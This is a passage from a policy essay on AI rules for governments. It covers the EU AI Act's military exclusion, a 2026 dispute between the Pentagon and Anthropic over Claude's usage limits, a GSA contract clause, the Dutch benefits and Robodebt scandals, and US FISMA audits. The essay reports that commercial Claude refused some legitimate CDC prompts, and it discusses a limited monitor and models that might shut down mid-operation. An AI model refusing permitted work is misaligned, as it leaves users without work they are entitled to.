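Member states can reply that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security their sole responsibility. Their agencies rarely build complex AI without industry, so if a private supplier's involvement were enough to bring in EU rules, the EU would regulate most of the agencies' tools and that responsibility would mean little. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that states define their own security interests but can't escape EU law just by invoking them.

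The exclusion may matter less in practice than its wording suggests. According to Vogiatzoglou, EU data protection law follows the Court's distinction, so it still applies when an intelligence service's AI uses personal data that internet companies collected. If the AI uses no personal data, neither law applies.

### A commercial model in the army

Suppose a European army buys a language model that the developer also sells to banks and hospitals. Officers use it to summarise intelligence reports and rank possible targets, and the personnel office uses it to sort applications for accounting jobs.

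The developer keeps its duties under the AI Act because of the civilian sales, but the Act doesn't cover the intelligence summaries or the target ranking. The Act probably does cover the job applications, since hiring an accountant isn't an exclusively military purpose, but the ministry makes that judgement first.

If the army had to follow the usual duties for its military uses, some would cause real trouble and others very little.

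| Duty | Possible damage to operations | Relief that this would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy and security | Little, since the army needs the results itself | A short delay in an emergency |
| Pass a check before first use | Holds up an urgent update | Use first, then check by a fixed date |
| Keep logs | Could expose operations if stolen | Secure storage |
| Register the system publicly | Reveals what the army can do | A secret entry |
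| Tell the people affected | Warns a target | Delay, or no notice at all |

None of these problems would justify dropping every duty at once, as the AI Act does. In the example, the target ranking is the hardest part to test, because a full test needs realistic data on what happened in past strikes, which may be scarce and highly secret. The army might have to accept more uncertainty about the ranking than a bank would accept about its own system, although the consequences of an error are much worse.

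Claude is an American example of how a model can lose protections when it moves from the civilian market to the military. For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government version has only a limited monitor that can't block anything and records risk scores Anthropic can't see.

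The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning AI that kills without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

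On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In it, he asked for models free of vendor usage limits that may restrict lawful military use, and required "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts to buy AI services.

Anthropic had been negotiating over such a term since autumn 2025. It agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, although he had threatened to label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

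On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a risk under two procurement laws.

The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the main memo, said that Anthropic wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Michael feared that the company might change the model's behaviour to suit its moral views. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor with control over lawful uses creates uncertainty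 for the forces that rely on it.

Anthropic answered that the limits reflected what its model could safely do. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and feared that the model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the department switch suppliers. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use the executive asked about.

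The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a security risk in Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, and the majority rejected the retaliation claim,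 according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but block the government-wide ban and the order against contractors' unrelated business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) called a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*.

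Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military system for analysing intelligence data, had switched to newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

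The dispute does not show that safety duties damage operations. Neither court found that Anthropic's two limits had stopped a mission. The nearest example comes from a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Safeguards meant for the general public did hinder the agency, and Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem by adjusting them for that user.

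The Pentagon also reasonably fears that a model could fail without warning. But that fear applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, and testing is the obvious way to reduce the risk.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the buying for civilian agencies, issued its own AI contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from the GSA's purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause covers AI the government buys but generally not tools that contractors use only internally, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

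A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance. It must also make reasonable efforts to keep a language model's answers accurate and objective. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

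The notice requirement is a useful safety obligation, because an agency can't easily tell that a supplier has loosened a model's guardrails. But it binds only the supplier. The agency gets the right to test the model and to stop using it, but the clause, as Will describes it, doesn't require the agency to do either.

Officials could also use their power to test for ideology to pressure suppliers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause a significant improvement on earlier drafts. He still saw "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" means different things to different people.

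### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's objection to a corporate veto has some merit. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a military that buys from four companies could end up with four sets of rules about war. A company can also change its terms for commercial reasons. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier refused to let its model help defend an unpopular ally.

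However, the executive is only one part of an elected government. "Any lawful use" leaves the limits to existing law, much of which is older than the technology. If Congress had debated AI surveillance and decided to allow it, a vendor's refusal would look more like an attempt to overrule voters. Where Congress hasn't addressed a use, the choice is between an official's judgement and a company's.

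The company does know more about how its model fails. It can reasonably decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, just as the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so. The government went further when it tried to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers. Such penalties could discourage other suppliers from warning about a model's weaknesses.

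Vendor limits are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon followed them, and they lasted only until the Pentagon found suppliers with fewer objections. A statute would bind every supplier and agency. It could forbid a use or permit it with conditions, and legislators would have to defend the choice in public.

### When neither law nor contract sets a limit

The OMB memo that governs civilian agencies' AI excludes national security systems. Even without a specific statute or contract term, the Constitution and the law of armed conflict restrain how the government uses AI. A model's training may also lead it to refuse some requests, but the Pentagon regards such refusals as a hazard, and a supplier can train a military version to refuse less often.

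Most of the detailed safeguards are the Pentagon's own policies and tests, subject to audits by the Government Accountability Office. The Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomous weapons and can rewrite it without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

The public may not even learn what the contracts permit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

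## Do courts, elections and constitutional rights already restrain state AI?

A government department that makes bad decisions faces several checks that a company does not. Voters can remove the ministers in charge, and the legislature can question them or cut the department's budget. Someone who loses a benefit can usually appeal to a tribunal at little cost, or complain free of charge to an ombudsman, an official who investigates public bodies. Freedom-of-information laws let journalists request a department's internal documents, but rarely a private company's. Constitutional rights such as due process mostly bind only the state.

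Defenders of lighter duties for government argue that AI rules would largely duplicate the restraints that courts, elections and constitutional rights already impose. Suppose a city uses software to decide which housing applications to reject. A tribunal can overturn a wrong rejection whether or not the city tested the software first. A customer rejected by a bank often has no such appeal, so the law has more reason to make the bank test its software. Defenders also object that a regulator who can block the city's software can overrule elected officials.

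But a tribunal usually sees one applicant at a time. If the software wrongly rejects one applicant in 20, most of those people won't appeal, and the tribunal may treat the few cases it hears as isolated mistakes.

### Coercion, exit and immunity

The argument for stricter duties starts from the state's power to detain people, tax them and stop the payments they live on. People cannot switch to another provider, so each error does more harm, and the state lacks the warning a firm may get when mistreated customers leave. When a benefits office wrongly cuts people off, its spending falls, which can look like success.

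The argument doesn't fit every public body or every firm. A public library's book recommendations coerce nobody, and a tenant may find that every landlord in town uses the same screening company. People being unable to go elsewhere is therefore a better reason to impose strict duties on whoever holds that kind of power than on government as such, although governments hold it far more often.

Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state for damages without its consent, can leave the person harmed even worse off. In 1946 the US Congress consented to many claims over negligence by federal employees, but kept immunity for discretionary policy choices. A court could well treat an agency's decision to accept a model's known error rate as such a choice.

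Such disputes can take years. Michigan's unemployment agency ran software called MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Several of them sued in 2015, and the agency argued that they could not claim damages from it. The state's supreme court rejected that argument in 2022, and the state then settled for $20 million.

People can sue the Dutch and Australian governments for damages more easily. Both countries also have free elections, independent courts and ombudsmen, so the accountability argument should be strong there.

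### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare allowance applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The model gave low-income applicants higher scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for counting foreign nationality as a risk factor.

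The officials' next steps caused most of the damage. They could stop the allowance and reclaim a whole year's payments over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. One mother, then a student with three children under six, received a bill for more than €100,000, and her ordeal lasted nine years, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database.

The checks on the tax authority worked slowly:

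- March 2017: Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The memo became public only in 2020.
- August 2017: The national ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the allowance of 232 families and called for compensation.
- 2018: Press reports turned the affair into a national scandal.
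- October 2019: The Council of State, the highest administrative court, began to require that repayment demands be proportionate. It had applied the rules strictly for years before that, according to Verfassungsblog (2021).
- July 2020: The tax authority stopped using the model. In the same month the data protection regulator reported that it had handled data on nationality unlawfully, for which the regulator later fined it.
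- January 2021: The government resigned over the scandal.
- March 2021: Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office until 2024.

The ombudsman was the first outside body to notice a problem, more than four years after the model went into use. The complaint concerned how officials treated parents, and the model got little outside attention until the regulator investigated.

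By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion of a budget of about €11.3 billion on redress. The minister gave these figures to the lower house of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

The number of victims is in dispute. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials. Palmen, now the minister responsible for the compensation, rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).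 She also refused to reassess the parents, so nobody is likely to settle the question.

Parents whose losses exceed the basic payment can claim more. The ministry expects about 26,000 such claims and wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

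Parents have gone to court over the delays. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times (79%). The agency owes the parent a penalty payment when it is late, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. The agency probably lacked the staff and procedures to obey, since Palmen admitted that the system could not cope with so many parents.

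### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income benefit recipients had reported to the welfare agency with the tax office's records. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the system spread that total evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system divided A$26,000 by 26 and assigned an income of A$1,000 to every fortnight. It treated the student's truthful report of no earnings in the second half as an understatement and calculated a debt. The student had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

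The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Counts of everyone the scheme affected exceed half a million. Some people sold their cars or took out loans to pay, and a public inquiry found that the scheme had caused suicides, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*.

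Here, too, the warnings came early:

- 2014: While officials were still planning the scheme, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law as it stood.
- Late 2016: The agency went from a limited trial to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.
- March 2017: A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Other rulings followed, but the agency neither appealed nor stopped.
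- April 2017: The ombudsman recommended clearer letters and better support for recipients, without challenging the scheme's legality.
- May 2019: Voters re-elected the government that ran the scheme.
- November 2019: The government gave up relying on averaging alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the debt unlawful.

The tribunal was the first outside check to notice the problem, 20 months after Robodebt began. Its rulings at that level were unpublished and bound the agency only in the case at hand, so the agency could cancel one debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. The average debt was about A$4,300, far less than the cost of a Federal Court case. Like US auditors, the ombudsman depended on the agency under review for information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office, and it listed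 the tribunal and the ombudsman among the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme.

In 2020 the government settled a class action. It agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop a further A$400 million in demands and pay 400,000 people A$112 million in compensation (RNZ, 2025), or about A$280 each.

The opposition won the 2022 election after promising a royal commission. Evidence from the commission led the claimants to appeal against their own settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average, which brought the scheme's cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt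 class action settlement*, but those who want an individual assessment, some of whom will have received their first letter in 2016, must wait until at least mid-2028.

### Checks after harm and duties before it

Courts, elections and inquiries mostly act after a system has harmed someone. Duties to test a system, assess its impact and monitor it apply before the first decision or soon afterwards, and they don't depend on a victim having the money and stamina to complain.

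Officials could have exposed Robodebt's flaws at fairly little expense by taking a few hundred past cases, requesting the payslips and comparing the real debts with the calculated ones before sending any letters. In the Dutch case, comparing risk scores by income and nationality would have revealed the skew. But the model's accuracy was only part of the problem there. An impact assessment would also have had to examine what happened to parents after a high score, because a small mistake could cost them a year's allowance.

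Some duties of this kind already existed. The Australian officials had legal advice in 2014, and the Dutch tax authority was subject to privacy law throughout. In both countries, outsiders first objected more than two and a half years before the system ended. Managers might have ignored a newly required assessment too. It would have made a difference only if someone outside the agency had read it and had the power to stop the launch.

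Catherine Holmes, who led the Australian inquiry, doubted that reform of the public service alone could prevent another Robodebt. She wrote that its success would depend on "the will of the government of the day" (quoted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). That is a reason to put such duties in a statute, which a government can't quietly drop.

A statute's wording also affects which systems it covers. The EU's AI Act lists tools that help to grant or reclaim public benefits as high-risk, so it would cover a model like the Dutch one. It would probably not cover Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's directive on automated decisions does not depend on that distinction, so it would be a better template for covering a simple formula that does great harm.

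### Did the existing checks work in the end?

The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, reviewed the Dutch case. Its *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) found serious failings in every branch of government, but concluded that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work". Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) called the opinion evasive.

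The Commission has a point, because both systems ended, both governments apologised, and both are paying compensation that would bankrupt most companies. In Australia, an election also led to an inquiry, which produced the evidence for more compensation. Courts can act earlier, too. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, on privacy grounds. The campaign groups that brought the case did not first have to prove what SyRI had done to particular claimants.

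However, AI duties would duplicate these checks only if the checks prevented harm as well as eventually correcting it. A €30,000 payment doesn't give back nine years, and no court can compensate someone who has died. On this evidence, the existing checks are good at establishing what went wrong and making the state pay, but poor at preventing the harm, which is what prior duties would be for.

Those duties can delay useful services. If software could pay housing benefit in two days rather than six weeks, every month of testing would leave tenants waiting. The Dutch compensation scheme illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy, although people rather than software make its decisions. Palmen's ministry estimated that the committee assessing extra damages case by case would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the ministry moved parents to faster routes. The flat €30,000 payment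 was quicker still, but if NRC is right, it went to thousands of people who should not have received it.

The harm from delay depends on what the system does. Delaying Robodebt by six months would have hurt no claimant, since it would only have postponed demands for money that people mostly didn't owe, while a six-month delay to a system that speeds up payments would hurt many. So it seems reasonable to let an agency quickly adopt software that approves claims, as long as staff handle the refusals, and to require full testing before software takes anything away.

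### What two cases can establish

These two cases are famous because they went badly. They show that a harmful system can run for years in a democracy with working courts, but not how often that happens. When an official drops a plan because a lawyer warns that a court would stop it, there is no scandal to study. The cases also don't show how governments compare with firms, which make automated mistakes that take years to come out too.

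The Robodebt and Dutch benefits cases are also better evidence about how public bodies respond to warnings than about the dangers of machine learning. Robodebt relied on arithmetic, and Dutch officials could have ruined parents without a risk model.

The Dutch and Australian cases are an especially weak test of constitutional rights. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to strike down an act of parliament as unconstitutional, though they can apply human rights treaties, and Australia has no national bill of rights. Stronger constitutional courts might have stepped in sooner. But the people Michigan accused using its software did have a constitutional right to due process, and they waited seven years to learn that they could claim damages for its violation.

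## How US agencies have kept their own information security rules

The third premise of the argument for lighter duties is that agencies keep the safeguards they set for themselves. Computer security offers a long test of this premise, because US federal agencies have worked under detailed security rules since 2002 and auditors evaluate the agencies every year. Congress wrote the basic duties, so the rules are only partly self-imposed. But the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the executive branch, settles much of the detail and oversees the agencies, and nobody fines an agency that falls short.

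### How the law works

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) required each agency to review its security every year, and its inspector general to evaluate that security independently. Agencies sent the results to OMB, which summarised them for Congress. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which revised the law and is also called FISMA, kept the yearly evaluation. The duties also cover systems that contractors own or run for an agency, according to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) by the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency.

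The law requires each agency to match its protection to the risk of an intrusion and the harm it could do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a catalogue of security controls, such as encrypting data or limiting who can log in. OMB gives agencies a year to adopt each new version.

Inspectors general then score the agency on a set of questions called metrics. There were 25 for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Each score is one of five levels, which CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency, defines roughly as follows:

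- Level 1, ad hoc: the agency has no formal policy and reacts to problems as they arise.
- Level 2, defined: it has written policies but does not apply them consistently.
- Level 3, consistently implemented: it applies its policies but lacks measures of how well they work.
- Level 4, managed and measurable: it collects those measures across the organisation and uses them to make changes.
- Level 5, optimized: the policies are routine everywhere, and staff update them regularly as threats change.

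OMB considers security effective at Level 4. NIST calls a control effective if it is set up correctly, works as intended and produces the desired outcome. An agency at Level 3 lacks the measurements to know whether its controls produce that outcome. Suppose an agency tells its offices to install security updates within two weeks. At Level 2, some offices ignore the rule, while at Level 3 they follow it. At Level 4, the agency also tracks how many computers miss the deadline and changes its procedures if too many do.

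An agency at Level 3 can follow its own rules and still fall short of "effective", so a count of ineffective agencies will include some that do what they promised but can't show that it works. Level 2 is the clearest evidence against the premise, because an agency at that level has a policy but doesn't consistently follow it.

Inspectors general average the scores but need not round the result mechanically. They may also call a program effective below Level 4 if they think the lower level suits the agency's risks.

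### One rating, step by step

One of the 2025 metrics measures how well an agency detects and analyses security incidents. This requires logs, which automatically record who did what on a system and when. In August 2021, OMB gave agencies one year to reach a basic standard of logging.

An agency reaches Level 2 on this metric if it has written procedures for detecting incidents. Level 3 requires it to use them consistently and meet the basic logging standard. Level 4 requires it to meet a higher logging standard, measure how well its detection works, and know what normal network activity looks like so it can spot anything unusual. Level 5 requires progress towards the most advanced logging standard.

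The auditors rated OPM at Level 2, below its target of Level 5. OPM had procedures, used them in investigations and learned from the results. But three years after OMB's deadline, 19 of the 55 systems the auditors examined did not meet the required basic logging standard.

OPM scored higher, at Level 4, on the other scored metric for incident response, which covers what staff do after they find an incident. Averaged with the Level 2 score, that put incident response as a whole at Level 3. Across the six main areas of security, OPM's averages ranged from 2.00 to 3.00. The overall average was 2.49, which the auditors assessed as Level 2.

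OPM rejected the recommendation to bring its logs up to standard. It argued that the auditors had already told it to collect its logs in a central tool, and that it "should not be penalized twice for the same issue". The auditors replied that these were separate requirements.

OPM was not unusual. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had not fully set up the logging that OMB required (GAO, *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation*, 2024).

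### The record since 1997

GAO keeps a list of government activities that it considers especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or in need of reform. It added federal information security to this high-risk list in 1997, before FISMA existed, and has never removed it. GAO widened the entry in 2003 to include critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and in 2015 to include the privacy of personal data. Remaining on the list for almost thirty years is a poor record, but attackers have also become much more capable since 1997, so an agency could improve steadily and still be at high risk.

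The yearly ratings are a better measure. Inspectors general rated the information security programs of 18 of the 23 large civilian agencies not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Eight agencies were rated effective in 2022, and no year since 2017 had more. Those totals don't separate agencies that ignored their policies from those that followed them without measuring the results, so the audits of individual agencies are more informative.

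### Six agencies in fiscal year 2025

NASA OIG's *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2025) rated the program at Level 3, meaning that NASA applied its security policies consistently but lacked good measures of whether they worked. On this evidence, NASA mostly follows its own rules.

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, did not consistently follow its own security policies. Its inspector general (SBA OIG) reported in *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* (2026) that the agency fell below the standard for effective security in nine of ten areas and had got worse in three of those nine. In the tenth area, incident response, it reached Level 5, the highest rating.

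The Department of Health and Human Services failed its information security audit for the sixth year running, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* (2026). The auditor, Ernst & Young, rated the department at Level 3 on the core metrics that auditors check every year and at Level 1 on the five supplemental metrics, all new in 2025. The department disputed three of the firm's ten recommendations.

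MeriTalk reported in 2026 that auditors at the Department of Veterans Affairs had found obsolete operating systems, unsecured web servers and database accounts with too many privileges. They also found network outages that the department had not fixed within its own recovery times.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did much better, reaching Level 4 overall and on 19 of the 25 metrics, according to EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). But when the auditors tested the software meant to stop confidential data from leaving the agency by email, it blocked only one of four messages. The auditors had sent the messages, which contained invented personal details, to an outside address while EPA staff watched. The blocked message had obviously fake numbers, such as a string of 1s. One of the three that got out had some of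 the same numbers in an attachment.

The vendor explained that the software looked for words such as "credit card" near a number. EPA staff said nobody had customised it for the kinds of data in the test. The agency had trusted the product to work and did not check it regularly. The EPA had also been slow to adopt new rules. NIST added controls on suppliers to its catalogue in 2020, but the EPA did not tell its offices to apply them until November 2023, almost two years after OMB's deadline.

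Of the six agencies, including OPM, one was effective. The six are not a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole government. But the results do show how much agencies vary under the same law and auditing method. NASA kept its own safeguards and the Small Business Administration did not, so it is not true in general that agencies do.

### Newer requirements

In 2022 OMB told agencies to move to "zero trust", under which a system checks every user and device each time, even those already inside the agency's network. By August 2026 almost all of 22 civilian agencies had a plan for this, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance that GAO checked, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* report of November 2026. Officials' reasons included limited staff and money.

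Some agencies had not fully documented their progress towards zero trust for the systems whose loss would do the most damage. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reports that thirteen agencies had documented progress for all of these systems, six had done so in part and three had not done so at all. The Department of Health and Human Services said that it tracked progress through its many component agencies rather than one central plan. GAO was judging plans and documents, so an agency's actual security, such as whether it checks every login, may be better or worse than those documents indicate.

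OMB has had trouble with its own part. A 2020 law covers agencies' internet-connected devices, such as cameras and building sensors. Agencies had until the end of September 2024 to list theirs, and by that July nine had said they would miss the deadline. Officials can grant waivers for devices that don't meet federal standards. According to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024), OMB gave Congress incorrect figures on these waivers because it had not verified the figures agencies reported. In September 2026 GAO recommended that OMB issue updated security requirements for such devices, with a timeline, and oversee how agencies carry them out. OMB did not respond to the draft, according to GAO's *Information Security*, a page that tracks open recommendations.

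The mistake over waivers matters for AI because OMB's AI memo also lets agencies waive safeguards. If OMB doesn't check what agencies tell it, Congress and the public can't know how often a rule really applies.

In 2026 GAO also made 12 recommendations on cloud security to the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). FedScoop reported in *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) that none of 24 agencies had fully addressed the practices GAO selected for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. That move is large and still under way, so the result is weaker evidence of neglect than a missed deadline for basic logging.

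### What happens to recommendations

GAO made 1,610 public recommendations on cybersecurity between 2010 and May 2024, and agencies had yet to carry out 567 (35%) of them. For recommendations about securing the government's own systems, the share was 26%. By April 2026, GAO (2026) counted about 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010. Agencies had acted on about 3,300 of them, leaving roughly 700 (18%) open.

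The fall from 35% to 18% is probably not a real improvement. GAO is unlikely to have made 2,400 recommendations in two years, so the newer total probably includes some that the older one excluded. An open recommendation also doesn't always mean that an agency is resisting it. All 40 recommendations in the zero trust report counted as open the day GAO published it, although 13 of the 17 agencies had agreed with them.

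Agencies eventually act on most of the Government Accountability Office's recommendations, although it cannot order them to. This is the most favourable part of the record, and it suggests that many failures come from limited money, staff or attention, and that officials will fix a problem once someone points it out. But in each of these cases, an outside auditor had found the problem. The case for weaker obligations assumes that agencies will keep their safeguards without that pressure, so the high rate of fixes supports regular outside audits more than it supports leaving agencies alone.

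### The 2015 breach at OPM

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that intruders had stolen records on about 22 million people. The files included 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, as well as background checks for security clearances, in which applicants describe their debts, relatives and drug use. US officials blamed hackers in China.

Since 2007, OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses in the agency's security management. In November 2014 the office found 11 major systems running without a valid security authorisation and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down. It also found that none of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with the identity cards that OMB had made mandatory. Requiring the card prevents an intruder from logging in with only a stolen password.

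The intruders had entered OPM's network that May with a login stolen from a contractor, and had taken the background checks before the November audit came out. They took personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM did not discover the intruders until April. In 2016, the majority staff of a House committee concluded that basic security controls OPM was already supposed to have could have delayed, limited or perhaps prevented the theft.

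In this case, auditors had warned about the kind of weakness the attackers used, which makes it hard to dismiss all FISMA findings as paperwork. But most agencies with bad ratings have suffered nothing on this scale, so a bad rating doesn't necessarily predict a breach. Large companies, including Yahoo, Equifax and Target, also had major breaches in the same decade, and a later section compares agencies with firms.

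OPM has since dealt with the login problem. In 2025 its auditors rated its strong login checks Level 3, for both ordinary staff and administrators with special privileges. Its logging remains weak, however, so it could again take months to notice an intruder.

### Are the ratings fair?

Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics are not useful because they don't always evaluate a security program accurately. They wanted the metrics to take more account of risk, staffing and agency size. GAO recommended that OMB improve the metrics, and OMB took no position.

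OPM, for example, received Level 1, the lowest possible score, in two areas of its audit where the gaps sound less serious than that score suggests. It had documented secure settings for most of its systems but not for two of them. It also had security profiles, which describe an agency's current defences and its goals, but lacked a complete written policy for producing them. Both scores pulled down the agency's average.

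For 2025, OMB tried to make the scoring more practical by encouraging auditors to focus on how much a weakness matters rather than on whether a control exists. The findings on logging and obsolete software would still hold under most changes to the scoring, because they describe missing protection, not just missing documents.

Veterans Affairs went further and rejected all 19 recommendations in its 2026 audit. It said the auditors had taken "a snapshot in time" and had not fully accounted for controls already in place. Its objection about timing has some merit, because the audit covered fiscal year 2025 and came out in July 2026. The department was also one of the five agencies that met all the zero trust guidance GAO checked, and the auditors closed six older recommendations because of improvements.

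But the auditors had found problems similar in type and seriousness to those of earlier years, and the same accounting firm had reported inconsistent security at the department as far back as 2019. The department also said that many of the recommended actions were "already underway", effectively admitting that those were unfinished. On balance, the auditors have the stronger case that the weaknesses persist, though perhaps not that every recommendation was still needed.

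Another defence of the agencies is that they are prime targets. They hold tax records, medical files and military secrets, and foreign intelligence services attack them constantly. They reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* overview page. Being targets explains the many incidents but not the low ratings, because inspectors general mainly grade how well agencies protect their systems. FISMA also ties protection to risk, so an agency that attracts skilled attackers has to do more than one that doesn't. Shortages of staff and money are a better excuse, but weak security puts the public at the same risk whatever the reason for it.

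### From computer security to AI safety

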